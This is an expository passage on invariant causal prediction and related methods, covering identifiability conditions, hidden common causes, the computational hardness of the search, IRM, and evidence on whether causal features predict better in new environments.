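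An analyst cannot recover a whole causal graph just by repeating the procedure for every variable. The method uses interventions on the causes but must exclude interventions on the outcome, and each variable would have to serve as the outcome in turn. An analyst who knew when each intervention happened and which variables it affected could drop the periods with interventions on the current outcome, but an advantage of the single-outcome method is that it doesn't require this information.

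## What invariance can and cannot identify

The direct causes of an outcome form an invariant set as long as no environment acts on the outcome itself, but an invariant set can also contain features that are not causes. In the running example, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, the set $\{X_1, X_2\}$ passed the test when only exposure changed, although the symptom score $X_2$ has no effect on the disease. An analyst who had found only this set could not have told from its invariance which feature was the cause.

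### Which sets are invariant

The symptom score appeared in an invariant set only because neither environment changed how the disease causes symptoms. An environment that also made the score noisier ruled it out.

Other features that are not direct causes remain in some invariant sets no matter what the environments are. If a factory's emissions affect the disease only through exposure, they add no information about the disease once exposure is known, so the set containing both emissions and exposure is invariant whenever exposure alone is.

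Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes the whole family of invariant sets. If no environment intervenes on $Y$ and two further conditions hold, then

$$S \text{ is invariant} \iff S \text{ contains every parent of } Y \text{ and no descendant of } Y$$

The parents are then the unique *minimal* invariant set, meaning the only one from which no feature can be removed without losing invariance. The two conditions concern what the environments reveal:

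- *Descendant activation*: for every set that contains a descendant of $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ given that set differs between some environments.
- *Parent activation*: the same is true of every set that lacks a parent of $Y$.

In the running example, either parent activation or descendant activation can fail while the other holds. Parent activation fails if only the symptom score becomes noisier, because the empty set passes. Descendant activation fails if only exposure changes, because $\{X_1, X_2\}$ passes. Both conditions hold when exposure changes and the symptom score becomes noisier.

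These conditions come close to restating the conclusion, since together they say that the environments expose every wrong set. It would be more useful to know which interventions achieve this. For parent activation, Patel suggests that it is enough for some environment to shift each parent's distribution given the other parents, provided the shift doesn't cancel out. An example from Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026), in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*, suggests that more is needed. With all coefficients set to 1 for simplicity, the process is

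$$X_3 = X_2 + N_3, \qquad Y = X_1 + X_3 + N_Y, \qquad X_4 = Y + N_4$$

One environment changes the variance of $X_1$ and another changes the variance of $X_2$, so the distributions of both parents, $X_1$ and $X_3$, shift. Yet $\{X_1, X_2\}$ is invariant even though it omits $X_3$, because $X_3$ depends on $X_2$ in the same way in every environment and $X_2$ can therefore replace it. An environment would exclude this set only if it changed how $X_3$ depends on $X_2$.

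### Minimal sets in simulations

Patel checked the theorem on eight random models with eight features and three parents, where the conditions held by design. At a sample size of 1,000, the test accepted the parents every time and rejected all their strict subsets. It also accepted nearly every set that added one non-descendant to the parents, as the theorem predicts. The test made no errors in the decisions needed to single out the parents in 38% of the models at a sample size of 500 and in 88% at 2,000.

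A harder simulation had 1,000 features, four parents and five environments. A screening step kept ten features, and the program then looked for the smallest set that passed. With 2,000 cases, it found exactly the right parents in 38% of runs and included an average of 0.62 false causes per run. Intersecting all the accepted sets, as the original method does, gave no false causes but found the exact parents in only 25% of runs. The ordinary linear version of invariant causal prediction did better than both, finding the exact parents in 50% of runs with no false causes, even though the relations were nonlinear. Each figure comes from only eight runs, so small differences mean little.

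The smallest accepted set is a risky estimate because one wrongly accepted set can determine it. If the test lacks the power to reject some single feature, the search stops before it reaches the parents. The intersection of all accepted sets is less sensitive to this error, since a wrongly accepted set can only remove features from it.

The intersection is safe only if the test accepts the true parents, and Patel found that this is hard to ensure without assuming linear relations. Two plausible tests, run at a nominal error rate of 5%, wrongly rejected the parents in about half of all runs and in every run when the relations were linear. The test the study adopted had error rates between 6% and 9%. Testing is difficult because environments must differ a lot to be informative but also overlap for a fair comparison. If every patient in one hospital had a higher exposure than every patient in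 the other, no two patients with the same exposure would come from different hospitals, so a test could compare the hospitals only by extrapolating.

### Ancestors and stable blankets

When the environments are too similar to identify the parents, an analyst can choose a different target. The four-feature example has six invariant sets: $\{X_1, X_2\}$, $\{X_1, X_3\}$, and every larger set that contains one of these. The table shows the result for different targets, with the squared error of the best linear predictor when every noise variance is 1.

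| Target | Features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Features in every invariant set (original method) | $X_1$ | 3 |
| Parents | $X_1, X_3$ | 1 |
| Features in any minimal invariant set | $X_1, X_2, X_3$ | 1 |
| Stable blanket | $X_1, X_3, X_4$ | 0.5 |

The original method finds only one of the two parents. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) takes the union of all minimal invariant sets instead of the intersection of all invariant sets. Here the minimal sets are $\{X_1, X_2\}$ and $\{X_1, X_3\}$, and their union contains all three direct and indirect causes of $Y$. The output no longer shows which causes are direct, but this may matter little to someone looking for ways to influence $Y$.

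Under faithfulness, removing the non-ancestors of $Y$ from an invariant set leaves it invariant, so the minimal invariant sets, and hence their union, contain only ancestors of $Y$. Treat the environment as a variable that affects some features and has no causes of its own. A set is invariant if it blocks every path between the environment and $Y$. Suppose removing the non-ancestors opened a path. Any collider on it would need a descendant among the remaining features, all of which are ancestors of $Y$. Every feature on the path would then also be an ancestor of $Y$, so the removed features could not have blocked it, and the original set would not have been invariant.

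Ancestry search depends more on the invariance test than the original method does. The original method outputs only parents of $Y$ as long as the test accepts the full set of parents. Ancestry search takes a union, so it can also go wrong if the test accepts a small set that isn't invariant. With too few cases, the test might accept $\{X_4\}$, and the output would then include an effect of $Y$. The guarantee for ancestry search therefore requires a test whose power approaches 100% as the data grow. Ancestry search finds nothing when the distribution of $Y$ is the same everywhere, because the empty set is then the only minimal invariant set.

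*Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2021) defines the *stable blanket*, a set of features intended for prediction. It excludes every child of $Y$ on which some environment intervenes, along with that child's descendants. Among the remaining features, it is the smallest set that makes the others uninformative about $Y$. In the example, it includes $X_4$, an effect of $Y$, because no environment has changed how $X_4$ arises. This halves the squared error compared with using the parents, but the predictor would become unreliable if a later environment changed that mechanism.

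### Environments that act on the outcome

All these results assume that the environments do not change the outcome's own equation. In the running example, no set of features was invariant when the variance of $N_Y$ changed. The same is true in general under faithfulness whenever the environment affects $Y$ directly, because conditioning on features cannot block a direct effect.

An analyst should therefore check why an output is empty. If no set passed, the data are evidence against the assumptions. If several sets passed but have no feature in common, the assumptions may hold and the environments may be uninformative. The check works only for changes large enough to detect. If the variance of $N_Y$ rose from 1 to 1.1, a test on a hundred patients per hospital would usually miss it.

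Such changes can help identify the causal graph under a different invariance assumption. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, assume that the function producing each variable from its causes and noise is the same in every environment, while the distribution of every noise term changes, including the outcome's. In the running example, the variances of $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ would all change, and the coefficients would stay fixed. They prove that a base environment and two others that differ sufficiently are then enough to identify the entire graph, even with nonlinear relations.

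For a single cause and effect, the proof uses the slope of the data's log density with respect to the effect. The difference in this slope between two environments is a product of two factors. One factor comes from the causal mechanism and is the same for every pair of environments, so it cancels when one difference is divided by another. The resulting ratio depends only on the effect's noise, which is independent of the cause. The corresponding ratio for the cause depends on both noise terms and is generally not independent of the effect, so the causal direction can be identified.

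This gives a whole graph instead of a partial list of causes, but it requires strong assumptions. Every noise term must change, no mechanism may change, and there must be no hidden common causes. The noise values must also be recoverable from the data and the mechanisms, and faithfulness must hold. A new questionnaire that altered how strongly the symptom score responds to the disease would violate these assumptions, but not those of the original method. The empirical support comes from synthetic data.

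### Hidden common causes

Suppose a hidden variable $H$, such as poverty, raises both exposure and the severity of the disease:

$$X_1 = H + N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + H + N_Y$$

$H$ and $N_Y$ have variance 1, and the variance of $N_1$ is $v$. The true effect of exposure is 1, but regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ also picks up part of the effect of $H$:

$$\text{slope} = 1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, H)}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1)} = 1 + \frac{1}{1 + v}$$

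If $v$ rises from 1 to 4 in a second environment, the slope falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and the test rejects $\{X_1\}$. It also rejects the empty set, because the variance of $Y$ rises from 6 to 9. The original method therefore misses the true cause, although nobody has intervened on $Y$.

The effect is still recoverable under a weaker form of invariance. Instead of a regression, look for a coefficient $b$ for which $Y - bX_1$ has the same distribution in both environments, without requiring it to be independent of $X_1$. Its variance is

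$$(1 - b)^2 v + (2 - b)^2 + 1$$

which stays the same as $v$ changes only if $b = 1$.

The environment is an *instrument* here because it affects exposure, is unrelated to the hidden cause and influences the disease only through exposure. An environment that shifted the mean of $N_1$ would also work. If it raised average exposure by 1 and average severity by 1, the effect would be the ratio of the two changes, which is 1. With two features that share hidden causes with the outcome, a single shift in means would give one equation for two unknown effects, so the analyst would need more environments or other changes in the distribution.

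Methods based on *additive shifts* use a related condition and assume a linear process in which environments change only the noise added to the features. Zhang and colleagues use this setting to extend their approach to hidden causes, with a condition from an earlier method, Causal Dantzig. This condition requires the average product of each feature with the residual, $E[X_1(Y - bX_1)]$, to be the same in all environments. In the example, this again gives $b = 1$.

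The answer depends on the shift being additive. If the second environment instead doubled the effect of poverty on exposure, so that $X_1 = 2H + N_1$ with $v = 1$, the condition would hold at $b = 4/3$. The method would then overstate the effect by a third, and we could not detect the error from these two environments alone.

Hidden causes can also make the original method return an indirect cause as a direct one. Add emissions $W$ to the example, let them be the only thing the environment changes, and give every noise term variance 1 at the start:

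$$W = N_W, \qquad X_1 = W + H + N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + H + N_Y$$

When the variance of $W$ rises from 1 to 4, the slope on exposure alone falls from 4/3 to 7/6, so $\{X_1\}$ fails. The empty set also fails. $\{W\}$ and $\{W, X_1\}$ both pass, because the environment acts only through $W$ and conditioning on $W$ blocks its influence. Their intersection is $\{W\}$, so the method returns emissions as a direct cause and omits exposure, the actual direct cause.

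The coefficients are also misleading. In the regression on both features, the weight on emissions is −0.5, although raising emissions by 1 would raise severity by 1. At a given level of exposure, higher emissions mean that less of the exposure probably came from poverty, so expected severity is lower.

The argument about removing non-ancestors also applies when some variables are hidden. So if faithfulness holds and at least one set is invariant, the features in the output, which are those common to all invariant sets, are ancestors of $Y$. When an analyst can't rule out hidden common causes, it is therefore safer to interpret these features as causes that may be indirect.

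### The cost of the search

With $p$ features there are $2^p$ sets to test, and early stopping doesn't always help. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, ask whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. They consider a simple version of the problem, with two environments, a linear model, and variances and covariances that are known exactly. The task is to decide whether some set of features has regression coefficients that are the same in both environments and not all zero.

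They prove that this problem is *NP-hard*. If an algorithm could always solve it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, then a large class of famously difficult problems could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Checking a proposed set is easy because it takes only two regressions, but finding one can be very hard.

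The proof starts from 3SAT, a logic puzzle made up of many clauses such as "A or B or not C". Solving it means choosing true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Gu and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into two covariance matrices whose invariant sets correspond one to one to the puzzle's solutions, so a fast search for invariant sets would also solve the puzzle.

The problem remains hard even if the environments are known to differ enough to identify the answer, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many competing answers. It also remains hard if each feature is correlated with only a few others, or if every wrong set of features differs clearly between environments.

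Choosing the best small set of features for an ordinary regression is also NP-hard, but the Lasso usually predicts well without solving it exactly. Gu and colleagues argue that no similar shortcut works in general for invariance. Leaving a weak predictor out of a regression reduces accuracy only slightly, but including even one variable that the outcome affects can bias the estimated causes, no matter how much data there is. If NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is commonly believed, then no fast algorithm can guarantee a reasonable estimate in every case.

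This worst-case result doesn't show that typical problems in genetics or medicine are hard, and a method can avoid this hardness by assuming more about the environments. Ni also notes that a computational improvement need not strengthen identification. A faster search finds invariant sets sooner, but if several sets are invariant, it cannot show which one contains the causes.

### Penalising instability

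*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the separate tests with one objective. It chooses coefficients $\beta$ to minimise the squared error over all environments plus a penalty:

$$\sum_e w_e\, E\bigl[(Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)^2\bigr] \;+\; \gamma \sum_{j:\, \beta_j \neq 0} \sum_e w_e \Bigl(E\bigl[X_j^e (Y^e - \beta^\top X^e)\bigr]\Bigr)^2$$

The weights $w_e$ sum to 1. The penalty is zero exactly when $\beta$ gives the best regression on the selected features in every environment at once. For large $\gamma$ the method therefore picks the most accurate of the sets with stable coefficients. The running example shows how the results differ from those of the original method:

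| What differs in the second environment | Original method | Penalised least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the symptom score | empty | $\{X_1\}$ |
| Exposure | $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_1, X_2\}$ |
| Both | $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ |

If only the symptom score becomes noisier, the penalised method finds the cause that the original method misses. If only exposure changes, it includes the symptom, because the symptom improves prediction and its coefficient is stable. The added assumption is that the coefficients of every set containing such a feature differ between environments. When this holds, Fan and colleagues show that the error in the estimated coefficients shrinks with more data as fast as it does in ordinary regression. This result applies to the exact minimum of the objective, and finding that minimum still requires a search over all sets.

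Gu and colleagues propose a related method that takes less computation. It adds a penalty $\gamma\, w(j)\,|\beta_j|$ for each feature, where the weight $w(j)$ reflects how much predictions vary between environments when feature $j$ is included. Once the weights are computed, fitting the model is as easy as fitting the Lasso. In the running example with a noisier symptom score, the penalty applies only to that score. If we pool environments in which $N_2$ has variances 1 and 4, the coefficients on exposure and symptom score are 5/7 and 2/7 when $\gamma = 0$, and they move smoothly to 1 and 0 as $\gamma$ grows. An analyst can therefore choose a compromise between the most accurate predictor and the causal one.

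Weights that take little computation are enough only if the features have a suitable low-dimensional structure. In general, the computation needed for the weights can again grow exponentially. Nobody can tell in advance which case applies, since the structure is unknown.

### Equalising the errors

NegDRO, from *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Nonconvex Optimization* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), avoids searching over sets altogether. With $R_e(\beta)$ for the squared error in environment $e$, it minimises the worst weighted sum of these errors, where the weights sum to 1 but may be as low as $-\gamma$. This is the same as minimising

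$$\max_e R_e(\beta) + \gamma \sum_e \Bigl(\max_{e'} R_{e'}(\beta) - R_e(\beta)\Bigr)$$

so a large $\gamma$ pushes the errors in all environments towards the same value. In the example with poverty as a hidden cause, only the true coefficient of 1 makes the errors equal, so the method recovers it although the regression slope differs between environments.

Wang, Hu and colleagues further assume that the process is linear and that the interventions are additive and varied enough. They prove that a gradient-based algorithm then approaches the causal coefficients, even though the objective is not convex, which could in principle leave the algorithm stuck at a bad solution.

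Equal errors across environments are not enough to identify the causal coefficients. Suppose the variance of exposure in the running example rises from 1 to 4 while the noise variance of the symptom score falls from 4 to 1. Coefficients of 1 and 1/6 then give a squared error of 5/6 in both environments. The causal coefficients, 1 and 0, give a higher squared error of 1 in both, so the method would select the wrong coefficients.

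### Probabilities for sets of features

*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats the invariant set as unknown and gives it a probability distribution. Each feature has a hidden yes-or-no indicator of whether it belongs to the set. The aim is to compute the probability of every combination of indicators given the data, assuming that the outcome depends on the selected features in the same way in every environment. An analyst can then see whether two candidate sets are nearly equally plausible, which a single selected set would not show.

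In exchange, the analyst must specify prior probabilities and a full model of the conditional distributions. Wu and colleagues prove that, again provided the environments identify the correct set, the probability concentrates on that set with enough data, and does so faster when the environments differ more. The exact computation enumerates all sets, so they use an approximation when there are many features. Zhang and colleagues found that even the exact version rarely recovered all the causes in their simulations, although those were set up to test a different method.

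### Searching with a certificate

Zhang and colleagues keep the search over sets but try to make it manageable. For each set $S$ they compare both the regression coefficients $\beta^{e,S}$ and the residual variances $\nu^{e,S}$ across pairs of environments:

$$I(S) = \sum_{e < f} w_{e,f} \Bigl[\,\|\beta^{e,S} - \beta^{f,S}\|^2 + \rho\,(\nu^{e,S} - \nu^{f,S})^2\Bigr]$$

The score is zero exactly when both agree everywhere. The estimator minimises the prediction error plus a multiple of this score and a small penalty for each selected feature.

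Comparing residual variances as well as coefficients helps when a symptom's coefficient happens to be stable across environments. In one of their examples, which has the same causal graph as the running example, the symptom score is $Y + N_2$ with a noise variance of 2 in one environment and $\tfrac12 Y + N_2$ with a noise variance of 1.5 in the other. The slope of the disease on the score is 0.5 in both, but the residual variance is 1 in the first and 1.5 in the second. A method that compares only coefficients cannot reject the score. In simulations of nearly this process, environment invariant least squares often selected the score.

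The computation uses *mixed-integer programming*, which handles yes-or-no choices together with continuous quantities. The solver first lets each choice take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the best objective. It then fixes choices at 0 or 1, one at a time. If the lower bound for a group of sets is no better than the objective of the best set found so far, the solver discards the group without examining its members. If it stops early, the gap between the best set's objective and the lower bound shows how far from optimal the answer could be.

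This doesn't contradict the hardness result, since the exact solver's running time still rises steeply with the number of features. For larger problems, the team used a faster procedure that adds or removes one feature at a time. On its own, this procedure doesn't provide the certificate, but its estimates were about as accurate as the exact solver's when the team tested both.

The same score can also test whether an individual feature is a cause. For feature $k$, the program finds the lowest score among all sets that exclude $k$. If that score is clearly above zero, every invariant set must contain $k$. In the running example, when both exposure and the noise in the symptom score change, the lowest score without exposure is about 2.4 (with $\rho = 1$) and the lowest without the symptom score is 0, so the test confirms only exposure as a cause. A simulation-based threshold limits the probability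 of a false claim in large samples, assuming a linear model without hidden common causes.

In simulations with ten features, this test found more true causes than the original method and kept false claims below the chosen 5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a weakness in Method II, the original test based on pooled residuals. In their example, the slopes in two environments are 0.2 and 0.8, but the pooled residuals have the same distribution in both, so Method II does not detect the difference in slopes, although Method I would.

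Their simulations with more features strongly favour the new estimator, but the team reduced the candidates to 10 or 15 features for the competing methods that enumerate sets, to keep the running time acceptable. The larger problems had more true causes than that, so those methods could not have found them all.

A test on a physical device is more informative because the device's causal structure is known. The device is a tunnel with a light source, two rotating polarisers and several sensors. The outcome is an infrared reading, and five of the 11 features affect it: the three colour settings of the light and the angles of the two polarisers. The data came from up to ten environments, with 1,000 measurements in each. Once enough environments were available, the new estimator had the best balance of causes found and false positives, even though it is a linear method and the polarisers act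 nonlinearly. The test for individual causes found fewer of the five causes but had fewer false positives.

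## Whether causal features predict better in new environments

People who recommend causal explanations often argue that causes are the features to trust when conditions change. A model that relies on exposure should keep working in a new hospital, while one that relies on a symptom score may fail. The argument rests on a theorem about worst cases, which Nastl and Hardt (2024) set out in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* before testing its relevance on real data. Suppose the new environment can be any distribution that interventions on the features could produce, however extreme the values they set. The predictor that follows the outcome's own equation then has the smallest possible worst-case error:

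$$\sup_{Q} E_Q\bigl[(Y - f_{\text{causal}}(X))^2\bigr] \;=\; \min_f \, \sup_{Q} E_Q\bigl[(Y - f(X))^2\bigr]$$

where $Q$ ranges over these distributions.

In the running example, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, a linear predictor has the form $aX_1 + bX_2$. If someone sets the symptom score $X_2$ to $x$, the squared error contains the term $b^2x^2$, which has no upper limit unless $b = 0$. With $b = 0$, setting exposure $X_1$ to $x$ gives an error of $(1 - a)^2x^2 + 1$, which has no upper limit unless $a = 1$. Exposure alone, with its causal weight of 1, has an error of 1 in all these environments, while the error of every other linear predictor can be arbitrarily large.

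The theorem assumes that the features include every direct cause of $Y$, that the equation for $Y$ stays the same, and that the interventions can be of any size. Each assumption can easily fail. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California, so the effect of a cause can differ between places.

### How large the shift has to be

The old predictor $f = 0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ has an error of 0.5 in the original environment, half that of exposure alone. Suppose the noise in the symptom score now has variance $v$ instead of 1. Substituting the equations gives

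$$Y - f = 0.5\,N_Y - 0.5\,N_2, \qquad E\bigl[(Y - f)^2\bigr] = \frac{1 + v}{4}$$

The causal predictor therefore has the lower error only if $v$ exceeds 3, that is, if the noise variance more than triples. The table shows the errors for other changes.

| Change in the new environment | Error of $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ | Error of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variance of exposure rises to 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
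| Noise variance of the symptom score rises to 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Noise variance of the symptom score rises to 4 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Symptom score no longer responds to the disease | 1.5 | 1 |
| Variance of $N_Y$ rises to 4 | 1.25 | 4 |

The last change violates the theorem's assumptions because it acts on the disease itself. Both predictors get worse, but the one that uses the symptom predicts much better than the other because the symptom score carries information about the extra variation.

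Strong shifts do occur, for example when a model trained on ordinary records has to predict the results of an experiment. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated this for lung cancer. Their models used smoking and diet, with or without lung volume, a collider that distorts the estimated effect of smoking. The models with lung volume predicted better on new cases from the same observational population, but the models without it predicted better in a simulated randomised trial, where lung volume no longer varied with the treatment. The simulation shows that causal features can have a real advantage, but the trial removed exactly the correlations that the models with lung volume had learned.

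### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction searches over sets of recorded features. This makes little sense for images, because the causes are objects in the scene and not individual pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which learns a representation $\Phi$ of the input. It requires that a single final predictor $w$, applied to $\Phi$, be the best possible one in every training environment:

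$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e$$

Here $R_e$ is the error in environment $e$. Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a simpler version called IRMv1. It fixes $w$ at the number 1 and penalises any environment in which rescaling the predictions would reduce the error:

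$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \Bigl[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \Bigl(\tfrac{d}{dw} R_e(w\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\Bigr)^2 \Bigr]$$

In the running example, suppose the noise in the symptom score has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. The derivative for $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$ is then 0 in the first environment and 1.5 in the second, which means that smaller predictions would be more accurate in the second. For $X_1$, the derivative is 0 in both environments, so a large enough $\lambda$ leads to the causal predictor.

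In the best-known test, Arjovsky and colleagues labelled handwritten digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then reversed a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green to match its label, except for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment, which got the wrong colour. If the two training environments are equally large, a model that uses only colour classifies 85% of the pooled training images correctly, but only 10% of the test images. A model that recognises the digits perfectly and ignores colour is right for 75% of images in every environment. *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) reports that IRM does well in the test environment by learning the digits, while ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the pooled data, does not.

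IRM replaces the hypothesis tests of invariant causal prediction with a penalty whose strength $\lambda$ the analyst chooses, so it loses the statistical guarantee. Arjovsky and colleagues expect that if the relation is only approximately stable, the penalty should still give an approximately correct answer, whereas a test might reject the true causes. IRM also allows the noise in the outcome to vary across environments. They prove that a linear version finds predictors that stay invariant in all environments, but only with more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the representation. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, which people use for images.

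IRM can select a non-causal predictor when there are too few environments, even in the running example, where a representation of rank 1 requires more than three. If there are only two, and the variance of exposure rises from 1 to 4 while the noise variance of the symptom score falls from 4 to 1, the predictor $0.86X_1 + 0.17X_2$ meets the IRM constraint in both, because regressing the disease on it gives a coefficient of 1 each time. Its errors are about 0.81 and 0.73, compared with 1 and 1 for the causal predictor, so IRM selects it. Invariant causal prediction would correctly return exposure, because it compares whole regressions on sets of features rather than a single weighted combination.

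Researchers soon found that IRM could fail in practice, and Nastl and Hardt credit Rosenfeld and colleagues with identifying major failures in 2021. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) varied the coloured-digit experiment so that colour, rather than the digit, had the stable relation to the label, and IRMv1's failures were clearest in this version. In another variant, from *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), IRM did no better than ordinary training under two different ways of defining the environments, although a model trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. IRM's success in the original experiment therefore depended on details of the set-up.

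In theory, IRM still has an advantage over ordinary training in some settings. According to *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), ordinary training remains biased when the data contain hidden common causes or effects of the outcome, while IRM can approach the desired predictor as the amount of data grows.

Several later methods change the penalty. Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in the size of the error between environments. It did well on the coloured digits, but unlike IRM, it penalises the causal predictor if the disease is harder to predict in one hospital because $N_Y$ varies more there. Another successor, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), uses conditional independence to separate causes of the outcome from its effects. Its developers report better accuracy in the worst environment than all the methods they compared it with,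 and competitive average accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four proposers, had found in 2020 that no such method consistently beat ordinary training on broader image benchmarks.

### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Nastl and Hardt tested the features directly on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from different environments. For each task, they used published research to sort the features into groups. They counted a feature as *causal* if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. The larger group of *arguably causal* features also included those that plausibly affect the outcome, or that both affect it and are affected by it.

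In the diabetes prediction task, for example, the environments were groups of people defined by race. The full data set had 25 features. Education, sex, marital status and former smoking were the four causal ones. Obesity and diet were among the 17 arguably causal features, rather than the four causal ones, because a diagnosis can change how people eat. High blood pressure and heart disease were among six features classed as effects of diabetes.

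The team trained 42,000 models, using methods from boosted trees to neural networks, and selected among them by their accuracy in the training environments. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments, up to statistical error. Compared with these models, the causal models lost significantly more accuracy in the new environment in seven tasks. They lost less in only one, hospital mortality, where they simply predicted the more common outcome. In all five tasks that had effects of the outcome among their features, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new environment.

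Five specialised methods, including IRM and REx, never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in the eight tasks with enough environments to run them. Invariant causal prediction found no causes in five of six tasks.

Some of this is because the causal models had so little information. For hospital mortality, they used five of 7,491 features, and in seven tasks they mostly predicted the majority class. But the conclusion does not depend much on how individual features were classified. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal group, and tried 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these sets beat the full feature set.

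The exceptions all came from a task that involved predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in the new environment, even though the skill almost certainly affects the answer, and nobody has yet explained why.

### Were the causal features really causal?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the comparison did not meet the theorem's assumptions. In the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the least stable relations to the outcome, while many features without a causal label were stable. They conclude that either the labels were wrong or there were hidden common causes.

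A third possibility is that some direct causes are missing. In theory, a relation is guaranteed to be stable only when it includes all the direct causes. If income depends on both education and local wages, its relation to education alone can differ between states even though education is correctly labelled as a cause.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome from a "causal" feature $x$ and other features $r$:

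$$y = ax + s\,b^\top r + \text{noise}$$

Models were trained with $s = 1$. The model with only $x$ predicted worse when $s$ stayed at 1 and better when $s$ changed to −1. This confirms that unstable features can harm prediction, but it is an odd illustration of the theorem because the equation for $y$, read as a structural equation, makes $r$ a cause of $y$ too, and changing $s$ changes the mechanism that produces $y$.

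In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden common causes. The earlier example shows how this works. Poverty $H$ is the hidden cause, $X_1 = H + N_1$ and $Y = X_1 + H + N_Y$, and $H$ and every noise term have variance 1. Let unpaid bills, $B = H + N_B$, be a sign of poverty with no effect on the disease. Suppose average poverty rises by 2 in a new environment.

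| Predictor | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$, with its true effect of 1 | 2 | 6 |
| $1.5X_1$, the best predictor from exposure | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| $\tfrac43X_1 + \tfrac13B$, the best predictor from both | 1.33 | 1.78 |

The predictor that uses unpaid bills is the most accurate in both environments, because the bills partly reveal the change in poverty. Predicting with the true causal coefficient is the least accurate, because it leaves out poverty. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires the features to include every direct cause.

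It is harder to show that hidden causes explain the results on real data. Reddy and colleagues estimate how much the relation between features and outcome differs across environments, and treat these differences as a sign of hidden causes. But they could also come from changes in the outcome's own mechanism. For example, states have different rules for food stamps, so the same household could qualify in one state but not in another. The estimates also look unreliable. For seven of eight tasks, the paper reports about 2 units of mutual information between outcome and environment given the features, although mutual information with a yes-or-no outcome cannot exceed one bit.

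Their accuracy figures are more useful. The table gives average percentage accuracy in new environments on tasks from a benchmark that Nastl and Hardt also used.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO (targets the worst group) | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
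| REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Most of the gain comes from adding the arguably causal features. The remaining features add little, and for three of the five methods they slightly reduce accuracy. The strict causal selection therefore seems to lose accuracy mainly because it leaves out probable causes. These averages use randomly chosen settings instead of tuned ones, which may put IRM and REx at a disadvantage.

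### With a few cases from the new environment

A hospital that adopts a model usually has some records of its own, so it needs only a predictor that works for its patients, not protection against every possible shift. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how causal knowledge can help in this situation. In their method, the analyst lists the sets of features that might be invariant, fits a linear model for each on the large original data set and uses the few new cases to choose among them.

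Their procedure first discards any candidate whose predictions differ too much from those of a model trained only on the new cases. If no candidates remain, it returns that model, which protects against harmful transfer. Otherwise it combines the remaining candidates, drops those too far from the combination, and repeats.

The number of new cases this takes depends on the *margin*, the difference in error between the best candidate and the others. In the running example, the candidates are exposure alone and both features. If the noise variance of the symptom score rises to 7, their errors are 1 and 2, a margin of 1. If it rises to 3.4, the errors are 1 and 1.1, and the hospital needs about ten times as many cases to tell them apart reliably. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on the margin. When the margin is small, however, a wrong choice adds little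 error.

As in the worst-case theorem, causal knowledge is most useful here after a large shift, but it no longer has to identify a single set of features. The hospital can keep a symptom that turns out to be stable. If it had enough data to refit the model completely, it would do best to use both features, since the refitted error, $v/(1+v)$, is below 1 for every $v$.

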